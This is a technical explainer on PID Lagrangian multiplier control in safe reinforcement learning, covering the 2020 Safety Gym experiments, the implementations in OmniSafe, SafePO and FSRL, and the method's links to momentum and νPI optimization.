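If the noise in successive batches is independent, the running average behind the proportional term reduces it to about a sixth of its original size. The averaging also delays the response to a sudden, lasting jump in cost. The smoothed error takes 14 iterations, or about 190,000 environment steps, to reflect half of the jump.

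The 15-iteration gap helps the derivative term in a similar way. The true change in cost between consecutive iterations is small, and noise can easily hide it. If cost rises by 1 per iteration, the 15-iteration difference eventually reaches 15, while the noise in it grows much less. The rule does not divide this difference by 15, so for a steady trend the gap multiplies the effect of K_D by 15. Changing the gap therefore requires changing the gain as well.

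The gap also prolongs the initial jump. Suppose cost is a constant 60 from the start and the stored values begin at zero, as they do in OmniSafe's code. With the 2020 settings, ∂ rises to about 48 over the first 15 iterations, then falls to about 10 by iteration 30. The derivative term adds a penalty throughout this period even though the cost never changes.

The settings also include a cost scaling of 1/10. If it applies to both the measured cost and the limit, an error of 35 unsafe steps enters the controller as 3.5, and K_P = 1 adds 3.5 to λ. The illustrative K_P of 0.1 in the table above would then correspond to K_P = 1 in the 2020 experiments. Gains copied between implementations can be wrong by a factor of ten if only one of them scales the cost.

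Adding the 2020 smoothing and gap to the worked example, with the same illustrative gains, gives λ values of 0.59, 0.92, 1.00 and 0.95. This sequence looks much more like the integral-only one than the PID one because four iterations are too few for the smoothed proportional term to build up. The original example is best read as a speeded-up version of what happens over tens of iterations in a real run.

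The gains also matter, because the illustrative K_I is large compared with K_P. Among other combinations, Stooke and colleagues tried K_P = 1 with K_I = 0.001. With those gains, 14 iterations into a constant violation, the smoothed proportional term contributes about 37 times as much to λ as the integral term. The proportional term still reacts far sooner than the integral term, but over about a dozen iterations instead of immediately.

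## What the 2020 Safety Gym experiments found

Most of the evidence from the 2020 experiments concerns PI control, which omits the derivative term of PID. Stooke and colleagues swept the proportional and integral gains over a wide range in four Safety Gym tasks. They tested the derivative term separately, in shorter runs with a few hand-picked gains. In another set of runs, they tested a way of balancing reward against cost.

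### Four tasks and 240 training runs

The experiments use all three robots but no Push tasks. The table lists each task's cost limit and approximate training length.

| Task | Cost limit | Share of steps that may be unsafe | Training steps | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 2.5% | 24 million | 1,800 |
| CarButton1 | 50 | 5% | 18 million | 1,350 |
| DoggoGoal2 | 50 | 5% | 100 million | 7,500 |
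| DoggoButton1 | 200 | 20% | 50 million | 3,800 |

Ray and colleagues had set the limit at 25 for every task, and under that limit PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward with the Doggo robot. A looser limit gives the robot more room to learn to walk, which may be why Stooke and colleagues allowed it one unsafe step in five in DoggoButton1. They didn't explain their choice of limits. Unconstrained PPO exceeded all four limits by a wide margin, so even the loosest one restricts the agent.

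For each task, the experiments tested K_I values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, each combined with K_P values of 0, 0.25 and 1. Setting K_P to 0 gives the plain Lagrangian update, which was therefore tested at all five K_I values. Each setting had four runs, each starting from a randomly initialised network, for 60 runs per task and 240 in total.

### The cost figure of merit

To compare so many runs, Stooke and colleagues needed a single number for safety during training. Their cost figure of merit adds up the violations over all iterations:

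C_FOM = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

The figure of merit sums the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit in each iteration. If the limit is 25, ten iterations at an average cost of 45 add 10 × 20 = 200 to the sum, as do 200 iterations at an average cost of 26. Iterations below the limit add nothing, however far below they are. An agent that stands still would get a perfect score, so the figure of merit has to be read together with the return.

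A year earlier, Ray and colleagues had argued against this kind of measure. They preferred the average cost per step over all of training, because an unsafe event carries the same risk whether or not the agent has used up its allowance. Their measure reflects the total harm caused during training, while the figure of merit measures how well the algorithm kept to its limit.

The sum grows with the length of the run, so it is comparable only within a task. An average excess of one unsafe step per episode at every iteration adds up to 1,800 in PointGoal1 but 7,500 in DoggoGoal2. The sum also counts noise as violation, because Stooke and colleagues estimated it from the training data. If the true cost is exactly at the limit and the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 unsafe steps, the sum grows by about 4 per iteration on average, even though the policy never violates the constraint. A policy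 that stays slightly below the limit therefore gets a lower sum than one exactly at the limit.

### What proportional control changed

With the plain update, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most Safety Gym tasks. In DoggoButton1, one of the clearest cases, cost oscillated around the limit when they trained with K_I = 0.01 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The return oscillated too, since the agent earns less when it acts more cautiously. Setting K_P = 1 with the same K_I damped the oscillations at all four limits, and the return stayed good.

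In the full DoggoGoal2 sweep of both gains, raising K_I under the plain update made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return fell at the high values. The designer therefore had to trade cost oscillation against return when choosing how fast the multiplier changed.

PID control removed most of this conflict. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation shrank to the level of the noise for every K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed relatively high for every K_I below 0.1. Two of the five K_I values, 0.001 and 0.01, gave both a steady cost and a good return. The lowest value probably did worse because the integral term changes so slowly that the proportional term has to hold the cost down almost alone, which it can do only while the cost is still above its limit.

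PI control improved safety in all four tasks, lowering the figure of merit when K_I was below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. With K_I = 1, the integral term adds each new error in full immediately, while smoothing delays the proportional term.

Stooke and colleagues also plotted the final return in DoggoGoal2 against the figure of merit, with one point for each K_I. The best points form a frontier, along which more reward comes only with more violation. PI control moved the frontier to higher returns at low violation, a region that no setting of the plain update had reached. The limit still reduced returns substantially. Judging by the plotted curves, returns on the frontier were roughly 8 to 14, while unconstrained PPO came close to 40 in the same task.

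The wider range of workable gains may matter more to a designer than the best score. Nobody knows the right K_I before training, and in a real application every failed attempt to find it may involve unsafe events. A method that works at several values of K_I needs fewer attempts.

### Why a very fast multiplier loses reward

Stooke and colleagues compared adding a proportional term with raising K_I in DoggoButton1, using a constraint limit of 200. They tested three controllers over 40 million steps: the plain update with K_I = 0.001, PI control with the same K_I, and the plain update with K_I = 0.1. PI control removed most of the oscillation. The plain update with K_I = 0.1 removed all of it but ended with a lower return than PI control.

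The share of the policy gradient that goes to cost is u = λ/(1 + λ). During the first 500 iterations, u swung between its extremes of 0 and 1 under the fast update but stayed fairly steady under PI control.

Noise in the measured cost can make λ swing sharply when K_I is large. Suppose the agent needs λ = 0.5, so that u, the share of the gradient that goes to cost, is one third. If a batch of unlucky episodes puts the measured cost 30 above the limit, then with K_I = 0.1, λ jumps to 3.5 and u to 78 per cent. If the next batch comes out 35 below the limit, λ drops to 0 and the agent ignores cost. With K_I = 0.001, the same two batches move u to 35 per cent and then to 33 per cent. Dividing costs by ten, as in the 2020 settings, makes each jump smaller, but several noisy batches in a row can still add up to a large change.

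When u is close to 1, the update contains almost no information about reward, and the agent spends the iteration learning to reduce cost. When u then falls close to 0, the next update pushes cost up again, so much of the learning in one iteration undoes the learning in another. With a steady u, the agent can improve its reward at every iteration.

Stooke and colleagues wrote that the lower return "appears to result from" the fluctuating control. This caution is justified, because they showed the two occurring together in one task. They smoothed the error that goes into the proportional term but did not report a run that combined a fast plain update with a smoothed error, which would show how much of the lost return comes from noise and how much from the speed of the multiplier.

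### Tests of the derivative term

The sweep contains no runs with a derivative term, so the improved frontier gives no evidence about the effect of K_D. The tests of K_D used DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200 and lasted about 12 million steps, or 900 iterations. One set had K_I = 1, K_P = 0 and a K_D of 0, 4 or 5. The other had K_I = 1, K_P = 2 and a K_D of 0, 2 or 4. In both sets, the derivative term removed the overshoot and made cost approach the limit more slowly.

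Cost approaches the limit more slowly because the derivative term can penalise the agent before any violation. With K_P = 0, any rise in cost triggers a penalty. With K_P = 2 and K_D = 4, the penalty starts later. For example, if the smoothed cost is 50 under the limit, it must have risen by more than 25 over the last 15 iterations before λ leaves zero.

Stooke and colleagues then raised the limit at 5 million steps (about iteration 375), from 10 to 35 in PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 in CarButton1. By then the agent had some skill at the task, and the higher limit allowed it to take more risks. With K_I = 1, the integral soon fell to zero, and a purely integral controller did not slow the rise in cost until the cost passed the new limit. Adding a K_D of 1 or 5 made the rise more gradual and reduced the overshoot.

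The one-variable example is a poor guide to these tests because it showed the derivative term prolonging repeated swings, while the tests mainly measured a single rise towards the limit.

The tests of the derivative term all used K_I = 1, the highest value in the sweep, at which the plain update already lost reward. They don't show whether the term improves on PI control at K_I = 0.001 or 0.01, where PI control worked best. Stooke and colleagues also reported no test with a falling limit, which would put the agent in violation at once. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* later found large differences in cost between values of K_D in a sensitivity test, which makes these gaps more important.

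### Balancing the scales of reward and cost

The right gains also depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but λ, the penalty per unit of cost, must be ten times larger to have the same effect. To get the same training run, the designer has to multiply the starting λ and all three gains by 10. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a run, because an agent that gets better at its task collects more reward and has larger reward gradients.

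Stooke and colleagues dealt with this through β, the optional balancing factor in their policy gradient:

(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C, with β = ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_C‖.

The bars denote the length of a gradient. If the reward gradient has length 3 and the cost gradient 0.5, β is 6. At λ = 1, u is one half, and reward and cost each contribute a gradient of length 1.5. If the designer multiplies rewards by 10, the reward gradient has length 30, β becomes 60, and reward and cost each contribute a gradient of length 15. The update is ten times longer but points in the same direction, so the balance between reward and cost is unchanged.

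The factor β also makes it easier to choose a starting multiplier. At the best policy on the limit, the two parts of the update cancel, so they must have equal lengths. Since β already makes the gradients equally long, this happens only when u is one half, which means λ = 1. λ should therefore end up near 1 in any task. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that this makes 1 the obvious starting value, although they started theirs at 0.

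One experiment tested balancing in PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, and multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without balancing, the three runs differed greatly. Multiplying rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing the gains by 10, and the Lagrange multipliers settled about a factor of ten apart, except for the largest, which was still rising. With balancing, the curves of cost, return and multiplier were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales.

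Further runs gave similar results, both with the plain update in PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal2 and with K_P values of 0.1, 1 and 10 in PointGoal1. Another version of β replaced the lengths of the gradients with a measure of how much a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each change the agent's behaviour. This version also worked, but its runs matched less closely.

This is convincing evidence that balancing makes a given set of gains behave the same way when the units of reward change. It doesn't show that one set of gains suits different robots and tasks, which also differ in noise and in how fast cost responds to the policy. The sweeps of K_I and K_P ran without balancing, so the effect of balancing on the frontier is unknown. OmniSafe's controller has settings for the smoothing and the delay but none for β, and its users have to adjust the gains when they rescale rewards.

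### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported result is that a proportional term reduces violations compared with the plain update. The improvement appeared at three values of K_I in each of four tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, even though each setting had only four runs and deep reinforcement learning runs with the same settings can end very differently. The improvement also matches the prediction from the equations.

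The size of the improvement is harder to establish because Stooke and colleagues presented their results as curves and scatter plots, with no tables of final return, cost or figure of merit. A reader can see that one curve is lower than another but cannot calculate an average improvement or its uncertainty. The figure of merit is plotted on logarithmic axes covering two or three powers of ten, which suggests that some differences were large.

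The inventors also claimed a new state of the art over the benchmark of Ray and colleagues, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only PointGoal1 had the same cost limit in both studies. The 2020 policy network had layers of 512 units and a recurrent layer, which lets the agent use earlier observations from the episode. The benchmark used a plain network with layers of 256 units. PointGoal1 also ran for more than twice as many steps as in the benchmark. Any of these differences could raise the return without help from the controller. The experiments did not include CPO, so the only direct comparison is with the inventors' own version of the Lagrangian method.

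Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel tuned the gains by hand and offered this as proof that tuning is easy. It may be easy for people who designed the controller and know the benchmark well, and Achiam had helped build both. The sweep shows that the choice of K_I matters less with a proportional term, but K_P, K_D, two smoothing constants and the delay must also be chosen. They did not report how many attempts it took to find good values for these settings.

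Achiam wrote in his thesis that Safety Gym is useful for judging whether a learning procedure works well, but not whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Its hazards are crude versions of those that real robots face. The experiments also could have covered more of the suite. Only one of their four tasks, PointGoal1, is among the six that Ray and colleagues had recommended for researchers with limited computing power.

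To confirm the findings independently, a different research group would need to tune the plain update with as much effort as the PID rule. Achiam's thesis illustrates why with research on rewarding agents for exploring. Several new methods had each seemed to beat the last, but when Taïga and colleagues compared them on nearly equal terms in 2019, the newer methods did no better than an older one. A fair test of the PID rule would use the same network and cost limits for both methods, and tasks not used to choose the gains. It would report return, final cost and total violation as numbers, with the spread across many runs.

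Later work meets some of these conditions. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that receive images as input, PPO with the PID rule met the limits consistently and most often outperformed the other methods. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used ten runs per setting and two cost limits per task. It also trained agents with fixed multipliers to estimate the best possible return at each limit.

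## How safe reinforcement learning libraries adopted the method

Stooke and colleagues wrote their 2020 code in rlpyt, a research library that Stooke and Abbeel had released the year before. Four safe reinforcement learning libraries, from two groups of developers, have since included the method. Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University produced OmniSafe and SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium. Zuxin Liu and Zijian Guo maintain FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning). Liu and his collaborators also produced OSRL (Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning), for agents that learn from recorded data without acting in the environment.

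| Library | Year | Algorithms with the PID rule | Algorithms with the plain update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 2022 | CPPOPID, TRPOPID, DDPGPID, TD3PID, SACPID | PPOLag, TRPOLag, DDPGLag, TD3Lag, SACLag |
| SafePO | 2022 | CPPO-PID | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag |
| FSRL | 2023 | PPOLagrangian, TRPOLagrangian, DDPGLagrangian, SACLagrangian | the same four, with K_P and K_D set to zero |
| OSRL | 2023 | BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag | none under a separate name |

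DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, so they reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. BCQ and BEAR learn from a fixed dataset. OmniSafe also has PPOSimmerPID and TRPOSimmerPID, which use a PID controller to schedule the agent's safety budget instead of the Lagrange multiplier.

Safe reinforcement learning libraries use similar names for different methods. "PPO-Lag" means the plain Lagrangian update in OmniSafe and SafePO, but FSRL's PPOLagrangian uses the PID rule by default. A paper that reports a "PPO-Lagrangian" baseline may therefore have tested either method, and the reader has to check which library it used.

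OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, the code behind the 2019 benchmark, is older than the PID rule and has only the plain update. General libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and Tianshou focus on reinforcement learning without cost limits. Liu and Guo built FSRL on top of Tianshou to add support for cost limits.

### OmniSafe's controller

OmniSafe puts the rule in a small class that any of its policy-gradient algorithms can use. The class follows the smoothed rule that Achiam described, with its running averages and delayed difference, rather than the simpler published pseudocode, so OmniSafe's developers probably worked from the rlpyt code. Their documentation is less faithful. It uses the incremental formula already mentioned and mistakenly gives the paper the author list of Constrained Policy Optimization.

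The published controller sums the errors and then multiplies the sum by K_I, while OmniSafe multiplies each error by K_I before adding it to the sum. Both give the same λ if K_I is constant and the sum starts at zero. If K_I is doubled during training, the integral's whole contribution doubles at once in the published version, while in OmniSafe the change affects only later errors.

OmniSafe stores the starting multiplier in the integral, which shrinks quickly if the untrained agent already satisfies the constraint. With K_I = 0.01 and a cost 10 below the limit, the integral falls by 0.1 at every update, so a starting value of 0.5 reaches zero after five updates.

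In OmniSafe, the derivative term jumps at the start of training because the queue of recent smoothed costs begins with a single zero. With a delay of 10, that zero stays at the front of the queue for the first ten updates, so the term penalises any cost, as if the limit were zero.

The effect of the false rise depends on K_D. Suppose an agent has a steady cost of 60 under a limit of 25, with the illustrative gains from earlier (0.1, 0.01 and 0.01) and the 2020 smoothing weights. At the tenth update, the false rise adds 0.39 to a multiplier of about 5.3, which is harmless. With K_D = 1, it would add 39. In OmniSafe's benchmark script, which updates λ every 20,000 steps, the first ten updates take up 2 per cent of a run.

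To fix this, both the queue and the running average need to start at the first measured cost. If only the queue did, the smoothed cost would still start at zero. The term would then have no effect for ten updates, and at the eleventh it would compare the current smoothed cost with the very low value from the first update.

OmniSafe can also cap λ, but only when two other settings, *sum_norm* and *diff_norm*, are off. The *sum_norm* setting is for objectives divided by 1 + λ. The *diff_norm* setting keeps both the integral and λ between 0 and 1, the same range as the cost weight u that Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling directly.

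The cap limits λ but not the stored integral, so windup is still possible. For example, if the cap is 100, K_I is 0.01, and cost stays 50 above the limit for 300 updates, the integral grows by 0.5 per update and reaches 150, while λ stops at 100. If cost then drops to 10 below the limit, the integral shrinks by only 0.1 per update, so λ stays at the cap for nearly 500 more updates, as long as an entire OmniSafe benchmark run. Clipping the integral at the cap as well, as *diff_norm* does at 1, would prevent this.

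### FSRL's controller

FSRL's shorter implementation follows the published pseudocode closely, with no smoothing and no delay. Its default gains are K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.0005 and K_D = 0.1. OmniSafe's class has no built-in defaults and reads its gains from the configuration.

The two controllers can behave very differently on the same costs. The table repeats the four-iteration example from the section on the 2020 algorithm, with a limit of 25. The OmniSafe column uses the illustrative gains and the 2020 smoothing weights, and the FSRL column uses FSRL's defaults.

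| Update | Cost | λ, OmniSafe's rule | λ, FSRL's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.59 | 5.27 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.95 | 0 |

FSRL's multiplier is largest at the first update and falls to zero by the fourth. Two thirds of that first value comes from the derivative term, whose gain is twice the proportional gain. OmniSafe's multiplier is still near its peak when cost has fallen below the limit. Both are valid PID Lagrangian controllers, but a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

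Without smoothing, FSRL's derivative term is sensitive to noise. The clip removes falls in cost and keeps rises, so noise alone produces a penalty on average. If the true cost is constant and successive estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, the term adds an average of about 0.56 to λ at the default gain. OmniSafe's rule has the same bias, but its running average reduces it.

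FSRL takes the derivative of the error, whereas the published rule takes the derivative of the cost. The two are equal while the limit is fixed, except at the first update, when FSRL compares the error with zero, as if the previous cost had been at the limit. The derivative therefore does not jump falsely when an agent begins under its limit.

The difference also matters if the limit changes during training, which FSRL allows. Lowering the limit from 50 to 25 while cost stays the same raises the error by 25, so the derivative term adds 2.5 to λ for one update. The published rule's derivative term would add nothing because cost has not changed. Whether this increase is desirable depends on how urgently the agent needs to meet the new limit.

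FSRL also extends the method to several constraints. Its base class gives each constraint its own controller and cost limit but uses the same gains for all of them. By default, it divides the objective by one plus the sum of the multipliers. A user with two costs on very different scales, such as collisions and energy use, would have to rescale them because the shared gains suit only one.

### Measured costs and estimated costs

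The PID rule uses the current policy's episode cost. In algorithms such as PPO, this cost can always be measured because they collect fresh experience before every update. Off-policy algorithms learn mostly from old experience, so their developers have to choose how to obtain it.

One option is to use the cost critic's prediction. Liu's earlier code for Constrained Variational Policy Optimization, a 2022 algorithm, included off-policy PID baselines that worked this way, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Episodes should all be the same length, according to the same page, because the prediction otherwise becomes unstable.

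Liu and Guo later changed their approach in FSRL, where the policy still learns from old experience but the multiplier responds only to costs from recent episodes. According to FSRL's documentation, the SAC and DDPG versions may fail when the multiplier relies on old data, but learn efficiently and perform well with fresh costs.

A likely reason is that the integral term drives the measured error to zero, so a consistent mistake in the measurement becomes a consistent violation. If the critic underestimates episode cost by 10, the controller settles with the estimate at the limit and the true cost 10 above it. Better gains cannot correct this, because the controller is already holding the estimate at the limit.

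OSRL's BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag learn offline, so they cannot measure cost from fresh episodes as FSRL does. Their controllers have to use an estimate of cost, which is harder to make for a policy that has never acted. The original argument for the method was that it responds quickly to violations during training, which does not apply offline because no violations occur during training.

### The libraries' own scores

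Peking University's two libraries, SafePO and OmniSafe, have both published scores for the PID rule and the plain update side by side. In 2023, Ji and colleagues tested SafePO's algorithms on 26 single-agent tasks, of which 20 were navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and six required a robot to run without exceeding a speed limit. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an undated documentation page, covers eight navigation and six speed tasks. The cost limit was 25 in both. OmniSafe trained for 10 million steps. SafePO's documentation also gives 10 million, except for the four-legged Doggo, for which it gives 100 million.

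The following table shows the number of tasks where average cost was over the limit at the end of training, and the number where the PID version earned more reward.

| Comparison | Tasks | Over the limit, plain | Over the limit, PID | More reward with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO: PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID | 26 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| OmniSafe: PPOLag and CPPOPID | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OmniSafe: TRPOLag and TRPOPID | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

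From the SafePO results, Ji and colleagues concluded that the PID controller reduced oscillation, because CPPO-PID's costs were less often in the "strongly unsafe" range during training while it earned similar rewards. But its final policies exceeded the cost limit more often than PPO-Lag's. In RacecarPush1, CPPO-PID's cost was nearly three times the limit, and it earned less reward. In CarCircle1 and PointCircle1, it earned about twice as much reward as PPO-Lag, but its cost was roughly twice the limit.

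The two findings are compatible because the first concerns costs throughout training and the second concerns the final policies. The second matters more to a user who intends to deploy the final policy. On the six speed tasks, which involve much less randomness, CPPO-PID met the limit on all six and PPO-Lag met it on five.

OmniSafe's scores are more favourable to the PID method, at least for TRPO. TRPOPID's average cost did not exceed 30 in any task, while TRPOLag's reached 60 in the humanoid running task and 40 in CarGoal2. With PPO, the PID rule did not change the number of violations, and it earned less reward in 12 of the 14 tasks. Some of these violations are tiny. In PointGoal1, for example, both PPO versions had an average cost just under 26.

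Across the eight navigation tasks, the standard deviation of final cost averaged about 15 for CPPOPID and 55 for PPOLag. This difference is consistent with the steadier behaviour the PID rule is meant to produce, but the standard deviations combine differences between runs and between test episodes, so they do not measure oscillation within a run.

The same algorithm can also score differently in OmniSafe and SafePO. In PointGoal1, the PID version of PPO earned about a third of unconstrained PPO's reward in both libraries, with cost close to the limit. In CarGoal1, it again earned about a third of PPO's reward in OmniSafe, with a cost of 31, but only 3 per cent in SafePO, with a cost of about 62. The same research group built both libraries, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the gap.

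SafePO's comparison of the plain and PID Lagrangian updates changes the integral term as well as adding the proportional and derivative terms. Integral control adds a fixed multiple of the error to λ, but SafePO's plain update passes the error through Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.035. The first step is therefore 0.035 whether the agent is 5 or 500 over its limit, and a steady violation takes about 29 updates to raise λ by 1. Integral control with K_I = 0.01 would take two updates if the agent were 50 over.

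Settings can also change between versions. According to a copy of OmniSafe's changelog on Safety CLI, a developer retuned the parameters of the PID and Simmer algorithms, so scores from before and after that change are not directly comparable. The libraries' tables are useful for checking that an installation works, but a study designed to evaluate the update rules, such as the one by Spoor and colleagues, is better for judging them.

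### How widely researchers use it

The PID rule is easy to obtain, but it is hard to say how many people use it. OmniSafe had 1,121 GitHub stars in a May 2026 copy of SourcePulse's page *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment*, and SafePO had 356 in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Stars reflect interest in a whole library with dozens of algorithms, so they can come from users who only run another algorithm, such as CPO.

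Lists of papers are also a weak measure of how widely the PID method was used. Ecosyste.ms's copy of OmniSafe's front page names six publications from 2023 and 2024 that used the library, including papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI, but not all six necessarily ran a PID algorithm. Citation counts for the 2020 paper would include papers that mention it only as related work.

Counts can also be too low, because FSRL's PPOLagrangian uses the PID rule by default and people who run it may report it simply as "PPO-Lagrangian". The libraries also share ancestry, and four implementations from two groups are weaker evidence of independent interest than four from separate groups.

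Individual papers show what people use the method for. HASARD used PPO with the PID rule as a baseline, and the 2024 work on policy finetuning used a similar controller as a component.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a real car in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. Their agent must steer around a sudden obstacle on a slippery road, where swerving too hard can make the car spin. They first trained a model on recorded data from extreme driving to estimate whether the car can still stay safe over the next few moments. They then used that estimate as the cost signal and trained the driving policy using SAC with the PID rule.

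In simulation and on the road, the policy reached its goal more often than the baselines, with smoother manoeuvres and larger safety margins. These results are for the whole system, whose main contribution is the new cost signal. They show that engineers trust the PID rule enough to build on it, but they don't measure how much worse the car would have driven with a plain update.

Development of the libraries has slowed. OpenTrain, a site that tracks code for machine learning papers, found in June 2026 that OmniSafe had last changed 460 days earlier, in March 2025. It still chose OmniSafe as the strongest maintained implementation for one 2024 safe reinforcement learning paper, but warned that the library might conflict with newer versions of other software. As of May 2025, SafePO's last recorded change was in March 2024.

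## How proportional control relates to momentum and the augmented Lagrangian

The 2020 paper left open how a PI controller for a Lagrange multiplier relates to known optimization methods. Optimization researchers later connected it to two much older techniques. Momentum, standard in neural network training, amounts to proportional control with a negative gain, so it makes the oscillation worse. The augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969, is PI control in a different notation and has convergence proofs.

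### The νPI update

Sohrabi and colleagues worked with a controller they named νPI. If e_t is the error at iteration t, the controller computes

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + K_P ξ_t + K_I(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t),

and clips the result at zero for a limit such as J_C ≤ d. Here ξ is a running average of the error, and ν sets how heavily it smooths. With ν = 0 this is ordinary PI control. With ν = 0.95 it smooths the proportional term exactly as the 2020 experiments did.

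Subtracting one value of λ from the next gives the size of each step:

λ_{t+1} − λ_t = K_I e_t + K_P(1 − ν)(e_t − ξ_{t−1}).

The first part is the plain gradient ascent update. The rest is a correction that depends on whether the current error is above or below its recent average.

Suppose the error has been steady at 20 unsafe steps per episode, with K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.1 and ν = 0. The table shows how much λ changes for four values of the next error. The last column is for an update with momentum.

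| Next error | Plain update | PI control | Positive momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.300 | +1.300 | +0.270 |
| 19 | +0.190 | +0.090 | +0.193 |
| 10 | +0.100 | −0.900 | +0.130 |
| −5 | −0.050 | −2.550 | +0.025 |

When the violation grows to 30, PI control raises λ over four times as fast as the plain update. When the violation shrinks slightly, to 19, PI control still raises λ, but more slowly. When the violation halves, PI control lowers λ even though the agent is still over the limit, because the current penalty is already reducing the violation. Once the agent is under the limit, PI control lowers λ much faster than the plain update.

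With these gains, λ starts to fall when the error drops below 91 per cent of its previous value. The general threshold is K_P(1 − ν)/(K_I + K_P(1 − ν)), so a larger K_P makes λ fall after a smaller improvement. Lowering λ early prevents undershoot, but it is premature if the improvement was only noise.

### Why momentum makes overshoot worse

Momentum keeps a running velocity v and moves λ by it:

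v ← mv + ηe, then λ ← λ + v,

where η is the step size and m, often 0.9, is the momentum coefficient. An error e therefore adds ηe to λ immediately, mηe at the next iteration, m²ηe at the one after that, and so on, for a total of ηe/(1 − m). At any moment λ equals η/(1 − m) times the sum of past errors, minus the part of recent errors that has yet to arrive. That missing part is proportional to a running average of the error, so momentum is a νPI controller with ν = m and

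K_I = η/(1 − m), K_P = −ηm/(1 − m)².

For η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9. The plain update already reacts late, and momentum delays it further, as the last column of the table shows for m = 0.3 and the same K_I of 0.01. There, λ rises more slowly than under the plain update when the violation grows and faster when the violation shrinks. It rises even when the agent has just met the limit.

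In the worked example from the oscillator analysis, the friction was 0.2 and K_P was added to it. Momentum that spreads each error over about 0.21 time units, a thirtieth of a full swing, cancels that friction, and any more momentum makes the swings grow.

Nesterov momentum, a common variant, has K_P = −ηm²/(1 − m)², which is never positive. Ordinary momentum with a negative m gives a positive K_P, which may be why earlier researchers found that negative momentum helped in games between two competing optimizers. But K_P/K_I is then −m/(1 − m), which is below one half when m is above −1. The best νPI runs described below used far larger ratios, about 170 in the fairness experiment and 10,000 or more in the layer-wise sparsity experiments.

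Setting ν = 0 and K_P = K_I gives the optimistic gradient method, which Popov published in 1980. It adds the latest change in the error to the current error, as if the next change will resemble the last one. The generalised version, which lets the two gains differ, is PI control.

This analysis also matters for SafePO's comparison of the plain and PID updates. The plain update uses Adam, which includes positive momentum by default, so this baseline may oscillate more than pure integral control would. The formulas above do not apply exactly to Adam's rescaled steps.

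### Experiments outside reinforcement learning

Sohrabi and colleagues tested νPI on three problems, none of them in reinforcement learning. In each, they changed only how the multipliers were updated, not the model's optimizer.

In one experiment, a support vector machine was trained to separate two species of iris with the widest possible margin. Each of the 70 training flowers imposes one constraint, with its own multiplier. The correct multipliers are known, so each method's error can be measured exactly. After a grid search for each method's best settings, νPI converged to the correct multipliers, while gradient ascent, positive and negative momentum, and Adam did not. Every method that did not diverge classified all the training flowers correctly, so training accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

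νPI needed a K_P of at least 1 to converge, and larger values widened the range of K_I that worked. Smoothing hurt. With ν = 0.9, no tested K_I converged.

The fairness classifier described earlier needed heavy smoothing because its multipliers were noisy under an unsmoothed proportional term. Without constraints, the largest gap between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate was 20 per cent. Gradient ascent and νPI both cut it to about 1.7 per cent, but training accuracy was 92.4 per cent for νPI with ν = 0.99 and 89 per cent for gradient ascent.

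The noise probably came from large changes in the classifier's weights between multiplier updates, which also happen to a policy in reinforcement learning. Sampling is a less likely source because each update used the whole training set. Smoothing slows the response to real changes, since an average with ν = 0.99 takes 69 updates to reflect half of a lasting change. νPI also had two more settings to tune than gradient ascent, which may explain part of its advantage.

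The sparsity experiments trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, under a limit on its density, the share of its weights that are active. A denser network is more accurate, so the best solution lies at the limit. In the layer-wise version, each of eight layers had its own limit. The table shows the violation range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest violation across the layers, in percentage points of density.

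| Density limit | Gradient ascent | Dual restarts | νPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The paper's main text gives 1.8 and 22.0 for a 30 per cent limit, but the appendix lists them under 70 per cent, and only the 70 per cent limit fits the relative violations beside them.

At the 70 per cent limit, gradient ascent made the layers 5 to 28 percentage points too sparse and reached 92.0 per cent training accuracy, while νPI reached 95.1 per cent. νPI used the same K_P for all eight layers.

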